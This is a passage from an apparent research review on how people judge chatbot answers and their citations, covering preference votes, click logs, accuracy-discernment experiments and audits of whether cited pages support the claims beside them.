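The coefficient β measures how much each extra citation helps. If β is 0.1, the two chatbots have equal scores, and A's answer has six citations while B's has two, the citation term is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. Without this term, the extra wins would raise the estimate of A's general quality.

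A positive β doesn't prove that citations caused people to vote for an answer. In an experiment, researchers can add links at random, but in public voting, as on Search Arena, answers with more links may also be longer or draw on better pages. Adding a term for length rules out length as the explanation, but others may remain. Comparing two answers from the same chatbot is a stricter test because it controls for the chatbot's overall quality. Chen and colleagues could do this for later turns of the PRISM conversations, where the association with length shrank to 1.8 points but did not disappear. Even if β measured the effect of citations exactly, it would be the same whether voters had opened the links or only noticed them.

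The result also depends on what voters are asked to judge. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Dermatology*, doctors compared ChatGPT with DermGPT, a specialised system. They preferred DermGPT's answers by 48.1% to 28.4% but ChatGPT's references by 46% to 23.5%, a split that a single vote for the better response would have hidden.

Judging answers together can also produce a different result from judging each alone. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, 17 people judged answers from a health system and Google's Gemini both ways. On yes/no questions about each answer, the two scored about the same on grounding in the user's data, though the health system scored much higher on trustworthiness (96.9% to 38.7%). When comparing answers side by side, people found the health system's citations more credible 76.9% of the time. Groundedness and credible citations are different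 criteria, so the format may not be the cause. But two answers can both pass a yes/no test and still produce a lopsided vote, because people who must choose will decide on even a small difference.

### Clicks and claims about checking

Researchers can study preferences without asking questions by logging whether people open a source, how long they stay and what they do next. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) gave 394 people one of four displays of sources, including a collapsible list and a sidebar aligned with the answer. The more visible displays led people to move the pointer over sources much more often, but people still rarely clicked. Whether these displays increased interest in sources therefore depends on which action counts as interest, and people may move the pointer across a link only to reach something else.

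A missing click is also hard to interpret. According to Columbia Journalism Review, participants in one study said they scanned citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times* to judge credibility quickly. A reader who does this has used the citation, but the click log doesn't show it. Another reader might check the answer in a separate browser tab, which wouldn't appear in the chatbot's records either.

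Asking people whether they check answers has the opposite weakness, since people are inclined to describe themselves as careful. Warren and colleagues' survey included the statement "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy", and agreeing with it is more flattering than admitting to copying an answer without reading it. This tendency, called social desirability bias, may partly explain why nearly all of their respondents said they checked answers at least sometimes.

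The rare clicks in He and Liu's experiment fit that suspicion, but they don't show how much people exaggerate. The participants weren't the people surveyed, and participants in an experiment may have less reason to check an answer than someone who plans to act on it. To measure the bias, researchers would have to ask people how often they check answers and also log how often those same people do.

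### The case for asking

Logs and votes cover only what products already offer. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the uncertain sentences of an answer in bold, but users can't vote for that if neither answer has it. Likewise, logs can't record clicks on a doctor's review if no chatbot provides one. Logs also don't show why a person ignored a link. The person may trust the answer, have no time, or remember that the last link was dead, and a developer would respond differently to each reason.

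Interviews can also reveal when people check answers. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of chatbot users by a research centre on news and technology, people said they checked when the stakes were high or when an answer contradicted what they already assumed. If that is right, they will seldom catch an error that agrees with their assumptions. Click records alone would not show this pattern because they don't include what the user believed beforehand.

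People's stated reasons only partly explain their choices. In PRISM, the reasons participants gave closely followed how they perceived an answer, such as how helpful it seemed, but had little relation to its measured features. But what they wrote about specific features was informative. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even when the requests came from earlier conversations. The relative importance participants gave to seven attributes, using sliders, added no detectable information about how much weight they gave to length.

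A model with no information about a person correctly predicted which of two answers that person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's written requests improved this by only 0.13 percentage points, and adding their slider ratings brought no detectable improvement.

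## Can users tell an accurate answer from an inaccurate one?

Users who want accurate answers can choose them only if they can recognise them. Warren and colleagues tested this in June 2025 with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person saw and rated one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked them to rate it again. Before they were told, people trusted chatbots that had answered wrongly almost as much as those that had answered correctly.

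### Ratings before and after the truth

The screenshots covered three topics: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, and how much labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The wrong answers had the same layout as the right ones and most of the same wording. One recommended watering the plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight, when it needs little water and indirect light. Another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, giving an acceleration of 8 instead of 2. The third gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct figure, and ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional.

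Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before continuing. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect answers 3.63.

Researchers often report a gap like this as an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary:

$$d=\frac{\text{average for right answers}-\text{average for wrong answers}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

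The effect size (*d*) was 0.16 for perceived accuracy and 0.08 for trust in the chatbot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a right answer has about a 52% chance of trusting the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw a wrong one, compared with 50% if accuracy made no difference. Once participants knew the truth, *d* for trust rose to 1.94, and that chance rose to about 91%.

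The second figure shows that people care a great deal about accuracy when they know whether an answer is correct. It may be somewhat inflated, because the second set of questions began by reminding participants whether the answer had been correct. The first figure is closer to ordinary use, where nobody tells users whether an answer is correct.

Warren and colleagues also varied what appeared with the answer. Some participants saw the answer alone. Others saw one of five displays:

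- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

None of these produced significantly more or less trust than the answer alone. The confidence label and the source icons each produced slightly more trust than the percentage (*d* = 0.13 and 0.16), but no other differences between them were significant. These two differences disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. The topic had a larger effect. People trusted the chatbot more after a gardening answer than after a medical one (*d* = 0.25), whether or not the answer was correct.

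Among participants who saw some expression of confidence, those who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers in the same group differed by almost the same amount. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so a label that carried no information about accuracy affected people's ratings about as much as actual accuracy did. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a well-calibrated label would have helped.

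In that same group, the gap in perceived accuracy didn't detectably differ between topics, even though anyone who remembers the formula from school can check the physics answer in half a minute. Participants had little reason to do the calculation, since they hadn't asked the question and nothing depended on their rating. Warren and colleagues suggest that the static screenshot and the lack of any decision may have made effects smaller. A patient with a prescription for labetalol might well have read the answer more carefully.

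### Bad advice that people noticed

A medical study found a much larger gap. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 adults, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. For each problem, two pieces of advice were accurate and one was not. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice 2.0 points less on a seven-point scale. This gap is more than one standard deviation if trust ratings varied about as much as participants' ratings of whether they would follow the advice.

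Participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate 75.2% of the time, and that the inaccurate advice was accurate 22.6% of the time. If agreement counts as acceptance, their discernment, the difference between these two rates, was 52.6 percentage points. Acceptance of inaccurate advice varied a lot with the error. Only 11.3% accepted the claim that heartburn is "never dangerous" and can be ignored, but 35.7% accepted that a headache with disturbed vision was probably due to eye strain or dehydration.

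Denecke and Gabarron also found no consistent effect from wording the advice confidently or tentatively, or from adding a disclaimer. When participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded, the accurate advice averaged between 4.8 and 5.8 and the inaccurate advice between 3.9 and 4.3, regardless of the intended tone. Advice seems to have sounded less confident to people who already thought it was wrong. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for advice with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% for advice without one. These comparisons are rough, because the disclaimers differed in wording and the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently.

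The gap was probably larger partly because the errors were easier to spot. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write the inaccurate advice, and they classified it themselves without a clinician. Anyone who believes you should see a doctor when in doubt could reject the advice to ignore heartburn without knowing anything about heartburn, but no similar rule helps with a dose of labetalol. Denecke and Gabarron had also chosen problems they expected participants to understand easily.

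Their participants could also compare the wrong advice with two correct pieces about the same symptom, because they read all three and could go back and change their ratings, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer.

An older experiment suggests that seeing good and bad answers side by side is not enough for users to tell them apart. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that patients had asked on a telemedicine site. Four doctors rated each answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. In the main test, 96 people each read ten questions with answers from a mix of high-accuracy GPT-3 answers, low-accuracy GPT-3 answers and doctors' replies from the site, without knowing who had written each one.

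| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who considered the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers accepted the worse AI answers only 8 percentage points less often than the better ones. The difference in trust corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2. This is much closer to Warren and colleagues' result than to Denecke and Gabarron's, even though each reader saw several kinds of answer.

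But the high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers were less different than those labels suggest. Four doctors rated each answer, and one "yes" and three "maybe" votes made it low-accuracy, while two of each made it high-accuracy. These doctors also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues later found that doctors who knew the source rated AI answers lower than human ones, while doctors who did not know it rated the two with no significant difference. Some low-accuracy answers may therefore have been better than their label, and readers may have been right to accept them. The study also used GPT-3, which is several generations old, so it is better evidence about readers than about the medical answers that chatbots give today.

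Using questions with definite right answers avoids the problem of sorting accurate answers from inaccurate ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The 25 people who saw only the problem and the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so their discernment, the difference between the two rates, was about 6 points.

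When these participants said they already knew the solution, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time. On the other problems they were correct about 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Each figure is based on few judgements, but the difference is large and fits the contrast between heartburn and labetalol. People often ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know, where they are least likely to notice a mistake.

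### Fluency as a substitute for accuracy

Readers who can't judge the content of an answer can still judge its fluency, but fluency is a weaker clue to accuracy in a language model's answer than in a person's writing. Someone who can write a clear paragraph about drug doses has usually studied them, whereas a language model's wrong answers can be as fluent and confident as its right ones, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin note in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on how people handle AI errors.

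Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score between the better AI answers, the worse ones and the doctors' replies. Readers nevertheless found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' replies, some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. When a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and gave a dense explanation of collapsed lungs and drainage tubes. GPT-3's one-sentence answer was more pleasant to read, but it contradicted the doctor by saying that surgery might help, though it was "not guaranteed" to.

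Specific details and practical instructions can have a similar effect. The wrong labetalol answer gave starting, maintenance and maximum doses in milligrams. The wrong snake plant answer was a short list of things to do. Specific figures look as if someone has looked them up, and a list of steps encourages people to start following it. Readers might therefore be less likely to do a second search after a precise answer than after a vague one.

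People's accounts of how they notice hallucinations fit this explanation. Among Ryser and colleagues' participants who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, and another 5% relied on intuition or common sense. These methods catch muddled or absurd answers, but not fluent errors.

Still, most of this evidence is indirect. In Shekar and colleagues' study, the doctors' answers differed from GPT-3's in content as well as style, and no one in these studies tested whether more people would catch a fluent error if it were rewritten clumsily.

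Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied the style of a chatbot's answers while keeping their claims the same. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from the chatbot. Three of the six answers were wrong. About half the participants saw versions that the chatbot had rewritten from a neutral style into a warm one, with emojis, an opening that praised the question and a friendly offer to continue. Participants could search the web or use any other source.

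The odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm, although this estimate is imprecise. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues stress the effect on wrong answers because only that one was significant. The simplest interpretation is that a friendly style makes people somewhat more willing to accept any answer. Only 7 of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it, and 4 of those 7 considered it a reason not to.

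### The cost of checking

A reader who can't judge an answer can check it elsewhere, but checking takes time, and people often use a chatbot to save time. Yazan and colleagues cite an analysis of information-seeking conversations in which 88% of the messages contained a claim worth verifying. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people who are busy with a task seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. The experiments above prompted people by asking how accurate the answer was, so their results may overstate how alert users usually are.

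Yazan and colleagues recorded checking directly, with a browser extension that logged the pages participants opened. 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for every one of the six questions. Another 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Yet when asked afterwards how they had decided what to trust, 115 people said they checked selectively, often when an answer sounded wrong. Some may have checked with other AI tools, but many people who believe they check when something seems off apparently check out of habit or not at all.

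The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people opened other pages. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to open other pages whether or not the answer was right, so their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

Opening more web pages didn't predict more accurate answers either, though the choice of questions may explain that. Yazan and colleagues selected questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. It does have the most, but it is a French territory, and the correct answer at the time was Suriname. A search would probably have turned up pages that seemed to confirm the mistake. Searching should help more on a question that an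 official website answers plainly.

People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right. But a participant who opened more AI sources than usual for a particular question was no more likely to get it right, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several tools. Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Other things being equal, the odds that they agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong.

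As a chatbot becomes more accurate, checking the answers a user doubts is less likely to reveal an error. Denecke and Gabarron's participants disagreed that advice was accurate for 58% of the inaccurate advice and 14% of the accurate advice. Suppose someone with those rates uses a chatbot that gives 80 right answers in 100. They doubt about 12 wrong answers and 11 right ones, so about half of their doubts are justified. If the chatbot improves to 95 right answers in 100, they doubt about 3 of the 5 wrong answers, but also about 13 right ones, and don't doubt the other 2 wrong answers. About four out of five checks of doubted answers would then find no error, which gives this person good reason to stop checking.

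These rates come from a study in which many errors were fairly obvious, so ordinary users would probably miss more. Some users know they might miss errors. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 14% were unsure whether a hallucination had ever affected them, and one wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Others may be overconfident, since 95.4% of the respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy.

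### Trusting the system and not the answer

People are bad at judging single answers, but this may not matter much. A user could instead learn how often a chatbot is right and trust it to that degree. Few people check a calculator's sums, for example, because they know that calculators are almost always right. Palod and colleagues made half of their AI answers wrong because people who trust every answer from a nearly perfect system are usually right, whether or not they evaluate the answers.

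With the chatbot that is right 95 times in 100, the person in the example above would make 85 correct decisions if they rejected all 16 answers they doubted, because they would reject 13 right answers along with 3 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would make 95 correct decisions, and would be better off unless wrong answers do much more harm than right answers do good.

Everyday use is a poor way to learn how often a chatbot is right, because users can count only the errors they notice. If a chatbot gives 5 wrong answers in 100 and its user notices one, it will seem 99% accurate. Someone who learns of a mistake may also lose too much trust. Among Warren and colleagues' participants who saw an expression of confidence, learning that the answer was right raised trust by 0.45 points on average, while learning that it was wrong lowered trust by 1.42. Each participant had seen only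 one answer, so a long record might affect people differently.

A single overall rate also hides differences between kinds of question, and users don't seem to be good at guessing where a chatbot is weak. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult each question was for the chatbot. Those who thought a question was difficult for it were more likely to reject its answer, which helped when the answer was wrong but hurt when it was right. Overall, they were slightly less likely to answer the question correctly.

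Someone who tests a system properly can tell users what they are unlikely to discover themselves. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI mistakes had weak and mixed effects. They consider descriptions of where a system tends to fail more promising, though the evidence is limited. In one experiment they reviewed, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task.

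A good track record would be enough for many everyday questions, such as how to water a snake plant, where a mistake does little harm and the owner will eventually see the result. But a patient who knows that a chatbot gets 95% of drug doses right still doesn't know whether the dose it gave is one of the other 5%, and has good reason to check it with a pharmacist.

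## Do citations raise trust, and do they support the answers that carry them?

A reader who can't judge an answer from its text can follow its links, if it has any. This helps only if the linked page supports the sentence it's cited for. But a link can reassure people before they open it, as it did one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees. Researchers have studied how citations affect trust through experiments and votes, and have used audits to compare the cited pages with the answers.

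### Experiments with real and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject. The researchers shortened the answers to at most three sentences and gave each participant answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got valid citations, which were pages a Google search had found for that answer. Others got random ones from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about house prices. Each citation appeared as a small number, and moving the mouse over it showed the page's web address.

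Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, an effect size (*d*) of about 0.17, and five citations did not raise it significantly more than one. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones.

Ding and colleagues also report that citations raised trust "even when the citations were random", but the experiment supports this only weakly. The claim seems to rest on two figures from one statistical model, in which answers gained 0.394 points for having a citation and lost 0.268 if the citation was random. Together, these give answers with random citations an advantage of 0.126 points over answers with none. They don't report a test of that sum, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so the advantage could easily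 be due to chance. The model also treats one participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

The direct comparison between random citations and no citations included only those cited answers whose citations participants had looked at. These averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. This isn't a fair test either, because people may look at citations mainly when they already doubt the answer.

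Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). That probably overstates how many they checked, since hovering showed only an address. People trusted answers less when they had looked at the citations, but this correlation doesn't show whether doubt led them to look or looking made them doubt. Ding and colleagues favour the first explanation, and one of their results fits it. People who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less, though they might have if the irrelevant address had put them off.

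Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment in the same month and found a smaller effect. They collected nine answers from Google's AI search, mostly on public policy, and showed 785 people the answers with clickable links and 814 people the same text without them. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a *d* of about 0.07.

Links significantly raised trust in the answers to only three of the nine questions, and one of those three answers contained a serious mistake. The question was about government policy to fight inflation. Google's answer included higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation.

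In some of the other answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a dead link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust hardly changed, and they conclude that links raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". But they left the other links in those answers unchanged, so the result shows only that people didn't react to one bad link. An answer with only bad links might have been trusted less. People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each answer. They showed no sign of noticing a bad link even in the first answer they read, which took them the longest.

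In Warren and colleagues' experiment, source icons had no significant effect on trust. The kind of question may explain some of these differences. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two answers they trusted more and measured how adding explanations changed their judgement. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective ones, people largely ignored the sources. Li and Aral's results don't fit this pattern well, since links made no significant difference to trust in the answer about adult vaccines, a topic as factual as any in the nine questions.

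Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral measured discernment, so their results are about trust alone.

### Which outlet an answer cites

Readers' trust in an answer may also depend on which source it cites. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted its source, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

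AOP has an interest in this result because its members supply the journalism that chatbots cite. Reeves uses the figures to argue that AI companies depend on publishers and should compensate them fairly.

A gap of 80 percentage points is also hard to reconcile with the experiments, which found differences of a fraction of a point. Reeves's article doesn't give the wording of the questions. If people rated a source and then an answer that cited it, they had little else to judge the answer by and may have wanted to be consistent. A better test would show everyone the same answer and vary only the outlet it cites.

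The figures Reeves gives don't support the claim in AOP's own summary (2026), under the same title, that the more people trust a source, the more likely they are to accept the answer without clicking. Almost half of the people who completely or somewhat trusted a source said they would click on at least one link, while hardly anyone clicked on sources they completely distrusted. Among people who completely trusted the source, 32% would stop at the answer, compared with 35% of those who completely distrusted it. People may stop because they trust the source and feel no need to check, or because they distrust it and see no point in reading further.

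### Votes for answers with more citations

On Search Arena, a public website, people put a question to two unnamed chatbots with web search and vote for the answer they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes cast on 13 models from March to May 2025. They added the difference in citation count between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model, which turns votes into scores.

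Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209 in log-odds per unit of a "normalized" difference in citation count, which is not the same as one extra citation. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. A one-unit advantage in length, with a coefficient of 0.334, raises it to about 58%. But citations were far from decisive. The three most successful models were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and such models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning.

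Voters slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media, which are not the sources people name in surveys. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest this is because Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when the question is about recent events.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes, but that could be because there were too few of them to detect one, rather than because voters noticed the contradictions.

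Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. This is plausible given how few people check, but a preference for thorough answers could produce the same pattern, because answers that make more claims have room for more citations of both kinds. Also, some of the claims with "irrelevant" citations went only slightly beyond what the cited page contained.

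Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tried to separate citations from content. They used 12,249 votes by 102 researchers on pairs of answers to scientific questions. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved papers and had at least one citation. Hou and colleagues controlled for length and for how much each answer contained that the other did not. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

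$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them three times, it has 12 citations but the same diversity. If it cites one paper 12 times, its diversity is 0.

The researchers tended to prefer answers with fewer but more varied citations. An answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with a citation count one standard deviation higher was 3.5 points less likely. In a smaller set of 169 votes by specialists, the same differences went with an 11.7-point higher and a 6.5-point lower chance of winning. Those specialists also marked down answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list.

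These results may conflict with Search Arena's less than they appear to. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, and an answer that cites more sources usually has more diverse citations too. Hou and colleagues' experts seem to have disliked answers that keep citing the same papers. The voters also differed, and experts with access to the papers may read citations more critically than the general public. Both analyses are correlational. Every answer in Hou and colleagues' data also had citations, so their analysis can't show whether experts prefer an answer with citations to one without.

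Developers also use language models as judges because they cost less than experts. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four models, which could not open the cited papers. On the larger dataset, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Their preferences on the number of citations differed. One model favoured fewer by 12.8 points, while two had no significant preference.

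Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists but not the answers. When they shuffled the words in the titles or changed the publication years, the models became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the answer. When they kept the titles but swapped the web addresses, so that links led to the wrong papers, the drop was only 2 to 4 points. A model that can't open links will probably miss wrong links, but they are worse than a wrong year for a reader who wants to check a claim.

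### How auditors score a citation

Suppose a chatbot writes that a museum opened in 1921 and is free on Sundays, and adds a link. Auditors split the sentence into two claims and compare each with the linked page, which they download. The page supports the first claim if it gives 1921 as the opening year. It contradicts the second if it lists a Sunday ticket at 8 euros, and is irrelevant to it if it doesn't mention prices. In large audits, a language model makes these comparisons and people check a sample.

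Support is different from truth. If the page is wrong and the museum really opened in 1912, the chatbot has made a false claim that its citation supports. The museum may well be free on Sundays even if the page doesn't mention it.

In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that citations fully supported only about half of the statements they examined. Seo, Jeong and colleagues cite this main result in *Verified Misguidance* (2026).

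Seo and colleagues' own audit is among the largest since then. They asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rate 761,495 pairs of sentence and cited page for how faithfully the sentence reflected the page.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that 613 people donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts, and newer models' answers to 1,000 of the same prompts. For each claim, they looked for support in the citation right after it, then in the answer's other citations, and then in pages the system had found but not cited.

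*DeepTRACE* (2025) audits AI search engines and "deep research" systems, which read many pages and write a report. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) summarises Xu and colleagues' audit of 98,020 claims. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) summarise Du and colleagues' test of deep research systems.

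| Audit | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) | Statements that citations fully supported | 51.5% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Accurate citations | 40% to 80%, depending on the system |
| Du and colleagues | Cited pages that supported the claim | 78% to 94%, depending on the system |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims with sufficient support | About 89% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations that did not distort the page | 69.4% overall, 55% to 88% depending on the model |
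| Amani and colleagues | Claims that the very next citation supported | 30% to 46%, depending on the system and setting |

The audits in this table used different questions, systems and standards, so their results shouldn't be read as a trend. They also counted different things. For example, an answer might have ten claims and four citations, each of which supports the claim just before it. It would score 100% in an audit of citations, because all four are good, but 40% by Amani and colleagues' measure, because only four of the ten claims have a supporting citation right after them. Both figures matter to a reader, because the first shows how far to rely on the citations and the second shows how much of the answer they cover.

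Auditors can judge only the pages they can download. Seo and colleagues retrieved 58% of the addresses, and the sites that blocked them were mostly forums, so they think their failure rates are too low. Rao and colleagues found that models had made up 3% to 13% of the addresses they cited, while Amani and colleagues put the figure at 1% to 2%. An audit that drops every page that won't load leaves out these made-up addresses, so the remaining citations look better than the ones users see.

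An audit can also be too harsh when a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, because neither page alone supports the whole sentence. Seo and colleagues' audit used ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which was already an old model at the time, though its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of three human annotators.

### Faithful citations and suitable sources

Most sentences that Seo and colleagues' models wrote either matched the cited page well or had no basis in it. So for most of the 30.6% of citations that failed, a reader who opened the link would not find the claim.

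Failure rates varied more between companies than between models from the same company. Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku, had the lowest rate at 12.3%, and its larger Claude Sonnet was within a percentage point of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed 42.3% of the time. A larger model from the same company did little better or worse, but reasoning sometimes made a difference. Perplexity's reasoning model used half as many citations as its ordinary model and misrepresented 18.0% of the pages it cited, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary model.

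A citation can support an answer and still point to a poor source. Seo and colleagues also rated whether each kind of source suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. GPT-5 did better by this standard, with 8.0% of its sources rated unsuitable, compared with 30.1% of Claude Haiku's. But GPT-5 often cited official sites for claims that were not on them, while Claude Haiku more often reported accurately what a blog contained. Someone who reads only the site's name would probably trust GPT-5's citations more, although they are much less likely to support the answer.

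A correct answer can have bad citations. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and described it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed.

Seo and colleagues write that up to 96% of users meet at least one misleading citation, but the figure is the share of one model's answers that had at least one citation with any of three faults, including an unsuitable source. That share depends heavily on how many citations an answer has. Claude Sonnet misrepresented only 13.1% of the pages it cited, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers misrepresented at least one page. One bad citation in 13 may matter much more if it supports a dose than if it supports a side remark.

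News answers have similar faults. Broadcasters found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers they tested, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*.

### Whether links mark the more accurate claims

Within a single answer, claims supported by a citation tend to be more accurate. Amani and colleagues had a language model score the factuality of ChatGPT's claims on a scale up to 5. Claims supported by the next citation averaged 3.47, while claims not supported by any page the system had found averaged 2.84. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of those pages and probably came from the model's training.

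But claims that rested on a page the system had found but did not cite averaged 3.33, almost as high as those with a citation. The score seems to depend on whether the model based the claim on a page, and the visible link adds little. Readers who don't open the links also can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one, so the difference between 3.47 and 2.84 is of little use to them. The scores are also approximate. In a check of the same kind of automatic scoring, the automatic scores were within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

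Answers with links can even be less factual, on average, than answers without them. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models that could choose whether to search. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them, and its answers to those averaged 3.50 for factuality, compared with 3.97 when it did not search. The other three models also scored lower when they searched. Searching wasn't usually the cause, since three of the four models, including GPT-5.3, did worse on the same prompts when they could not search. The models search when a question is hard for them, so an answer with links is more likely to be an answer to a hard question. Users who are reassured by the links may therefore be less careful with answers that need more checking.

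### The value of links that few people open

Links can be useful even if most people ignore them, because a journalist, a researcher or the publisher of the cited page, for example, can use them to find errors. Seo and colleagues could compare 761,495 sentences with their sources only because the models had named the sources.

This argument works better for an encyclopedia than for a chatbot. If one reader in a thousand corrects a mistake in a Wikipedia article, the other 999 benefit. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so finding an error usually helps only the user who found it, unless that user reports it and the developer changes the system. Search engines' AI summaries are in between, because many people who type the same question may see nearly the same text.

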